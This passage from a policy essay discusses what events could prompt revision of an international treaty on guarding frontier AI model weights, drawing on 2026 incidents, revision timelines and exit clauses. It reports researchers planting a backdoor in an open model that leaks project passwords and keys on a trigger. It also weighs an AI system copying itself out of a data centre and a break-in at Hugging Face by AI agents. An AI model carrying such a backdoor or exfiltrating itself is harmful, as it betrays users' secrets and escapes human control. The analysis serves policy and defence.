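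A theft would also give the victim a grievance, which could make cooperation harder. The distillation dispute shows how this might happen. On 16 July 2026, 15 days after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Six days later, a White House official accused Moonshot of building it with know-how taken from Anthropic. In the opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Khalid says that the administration published no proof and that two weeks was too short to distil and train such a model. The allegation still became one of three items on the agenda for September's talks, and Khalid thought it the most likely of the three to damage them.

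A theft followed by mass harm would put far more pressure on governments. But investigators would have to connect the harm to the stolen copy, which could be difficult when open models are only months behind the frontier. In July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but could not tell whether they ran on a company's hosted model or an open one until OpenAI came forward. If a stolen model's role remained uncertain, legislators might restrict the release of all powerful models without changing the rules on guarding weights.

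Sabotage might go unnoticed for longer still. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open Qwen model using a public dataset and one rented chip. While the model was working as a coding agent, a particular trigger made it leak the project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought almost none of the checks companies now run would detect the backdoor. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about one in 5,000 of a model's parameters.

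If someone found such a backdoor in a widely used model, the obvious response would be to require developers to sign their files cryptographically, so that users can check that they have the original. Rivals could easily accept this modest requirement. It would not catch sabotage during training, because the developer would sign the corrupted model as genuine.

An AI system copying itself out of a data centre might be a better starting point for a treaty than a theft by a spy. The government of the country where it happened would have no foreign state to blame, and the copy could threaten other countries too. The US and Chinese governments have both said that people must keep control of AI. But the first such copy might be impossible to recall, just like a stolen one.

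A measured capability is the only candidate trigger that doesn't require a theft, sabotage or escape to happen first. In March 2025 Anthropic said it would add security measures before releasing any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It planned a similar response if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A treaty could use the same kind of test, though governments would want someone other than the developer to run it.

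The capability threshold would have to be set well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because RAND expects its SL3 controls to take six to twelve months to put in place. If the threshold were set at the dangerous level, a model's weights could remain poorly guarded for up to a year after crossing it. SL5 would require several years' warning, and no one can forecast AI capabilities that far ahead with confidence. Developers should therefore start on the slowest measures, such as buildings and chip design, without waiting for a test result.

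### What the events of 2026 changed

Claude Mythos Preview shows that a capability alone can change government policy. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic revealed the model's hacking ability in April (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). About eight weeks later, on 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409.

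The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners receive them. Agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement, including a classified test for which models it covers (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The order opens by praising the administration for not stifling innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", and it states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence.

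An earlier draft of the order set the access period at 90 days. Many companies wanted a shorter one, and Trump postponed the signing in May because he worried that the order would weaken the United States against China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos accelerated policy work that officials had already begun, so the order took longer than eight weeks. The order deals with what a model can do after release and does not require anyone to guard the weights.

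The government did impose a binding rule that month. After a way around Fable 5's safeguards came to light, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's new models, then withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. A single exposed weakness led to a rule quickly, but the rule applied to only one company and left no lasting standard.

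The July break-in at Hugging Face, which was nearly a case of self-copying, mostly changed what companies did. OpenAI promised stricter controls on such tests and a joint review with Hugging Face (ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*). It later signed agreements with four outside evaluators. Two months after the break-in, American and Chinese officials discussed AI-directed cyberattacks, and their presidents agreed to create an incident channel. The break-in may have helped bring this about, but other attacks had also worried both governments. Congress passed no law in response to the break-in.

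The response to a change in technology in December was more orderly. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to upgrade their encryption and isolate equipment they could not fix at once (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

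Officials could act quickly because replacement standards already existed. A rule requiring new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant encryption was due to start on 1 January, and an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030 (Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*). The December warning sped up a plan already under way. RAND's SL3 controls could let a government act as quickly to protect weights if it adopted them before it needed them.

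The discoveries also give spies another reason to break into AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but their statement suggests they are continuing (AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)).

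None of these events produced a legal duty to guard weights. The largest known security measure of the year was Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, which the company made on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred (Mathur).

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Negotiators can rely less on shocks by specifying in a treaty which events will reopen its rules, the simplest being a set date. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a law Anthropic has proposed, under which the government would review at least once a year which developers the law covers. The criteria for coverage would start with computing power and spending, then shift towards measured capabilities.

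A review date does not guarantee a revision, as the nuclear material convention's 1992 conference showed. A treaty on weights could, for example, require its technical body to hire a team to attack a sample of sites before each review. The body would then have to either revise the controls that failed or explain in writing why they were still adequate.

The release schedule of reviews could also depend on new models instead of fixed dates. Amodei wants companies to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable model to help develop the next one, and Amodei has proposed that the law begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days (IANS). Inspectors could use that time to check how the company protects the new weights.

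An incident report could also start a revision. Anthropic's proposed law would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents. A treaty on weights should define such incidents to include any theft and any attempt that got past a major defence, even if nobody was hurt. This would avoid the gap in California's law. The treaty could require the technical body to meet within two weeks of a report and let it impose temporary controls. The permanent change would then go into a technical annex by tacit acceptance.

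These clauses mostly make rules stricter, but a treaty also needs a way to relax them and a way for a government to leave. Finke studies this problem for an agreement that would cap the computing power used to train AI. He examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

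Finke rates each possible condition for relaxing the cap by how accurately it reflects the remaining danger, how easily states can verify it, how much control it leaves to each state, and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | State control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
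| A state reports extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke combines the most accurate condition with the one that has the best precedent, because the first has little precedent and the second is inaccurate. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice.

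He derives the four months from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

A treaty on weight security should continue by default and stop covering individual models once open ones match them. Governments will want an end date for a cap on training, because it stops companies from doing something they want to do, but a duty to guard weights remains useful as long as closed models are worth stealing. If that duty expired because governments could not agree on its replacement, every developer's legal obligations would lapse at once, as security obligations for American chemical plants did in 2023.

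Four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty on weights would probably be enough. A departing state could stop inspecting data centres that held other countries' models, so the owners would need time to delete those copies and move customers elsewhere. The treaty could forbid the state from interfering. Neither measure would help against a host that had already made a secret copy.

An exit clause may make governments more willing to join, but it can also cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Leaving it out of an agreement on weights might do more harm than good, since the United States and China are unlikely to accept a permanent duty while AI is changing so quickly.

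### An 11-year revision and a 19-month one

Amodei warned in June that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). International procedures vary so much in speed that only some would be too slow on that timeline.

Anthropic's releases give a rough measure of the pace. The company introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 by early September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is three models in the seven months after Mythos Preview, or about one every ten weeks. The table considers a hypothetical text, adopted by governments in April 2026, that covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It assumes that this pace continues and that the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year.

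| Earlier revision | Time from adoption to legal effect | New text would apply from | New Anthropic models by then | Operations needed for a capability that took 10^26 at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation amendment of 2001 | 7 months | November 2026 | 3 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Ship and port security code | 19 months | November 2027 | 8 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Nuclear material amendment | 130 months | February 2037 | 56 | 7 × 10^20 |

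The last row shows that a numerical threshold would be useless long before a treaty on the nuclear schedule took effect, although it is not a forecast, because neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for 11 years. On the shipping schedule, a developer could match the original capability with less than a fifth of the computing power, so the threshold would already miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

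These periods also exclude the time it took to agree on a text. With that included, the ship code took 34 months and the nuclear amendment 15 years. A rule prompted by Mythos Preview would apply from February 2029 on the first schedule and from 2041 on the second.

The effect of a 19-month delay depends on what the text contains. A general duty to protect weights against a described attacker would still make sense after 19 months, even though the attacker would have better tools by then, but a list of approved software would not. For SL5, even 19 months might not be the main delay, since engineers hope to make that level achievable only by 2028 or 2029, and governments could pass the law while the buildings were under construction.

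Mythos Preview's lead in browser attacks lasted about four months, so even the seven-month aviation schedule would have been too slow to protect it. A treaty prompted by alarm over one model could protect later models, but only a rule already in force can protect that model.

### Thefts that nobody notices

A theft can prompt a new rule only if someone detects it, identifies it as a theft of weights and makes it public. If developers detected half of all thefts, investigators established what was taken in half of those cases, and the company or government disclosed 40 per cent of the thefts identified, one theft in ten would become public. On average, nine undisclosed thefts would precede the first public one.

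If the yearly chance of a theft were 20 per cent, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 67 per cent, but the chance of a publicly confirmed one would be less than 10 per cent. A government that waited for confirmation would probably act only well after the first theft. It could also learn very little from two years without a confirmed theft, because that would happen 96 per cent of the time even at this rate. These inputs are invented, but RAND's interviews also suggest that most top-level state attacks stay secret.

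Some people may know about a theft without its details becoming public. Gladstone AI's researchers heard about one, but the public account in TIME named neither the company nor what was stolen. A company may stay quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency that learns of a theft by spying on the thief has good reason not to disclose it.

It is not easy to verify that no weights have been stolen, although Finke rates an absence of AI-related incidents as easy to verify and may be right about accidents that hurt people. A treaty clause that relaxed security after several years without a reported theft would also give developers and governments a reason not to look for thefts.

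Test attacks can trigger a revision without proof that anyone stole a real model, because they reveal a weakness whether or not a spy has already used it. If a hired team reaches a decoy file at two of ten sampled sites, governments have grounds to revise the controls. Capability tests and fixed review dates can also serve as triggers without a known theft.

The law can also make disclosure less damaging to companies. Under a duty of conduct, a company that followed the rules can report a theft without admitting that it broke the law. Governments could strengthen the incentive to report by penalising late reports and keeping the technical details confidential. They could still publish the number of thefts and serious attempts each year.
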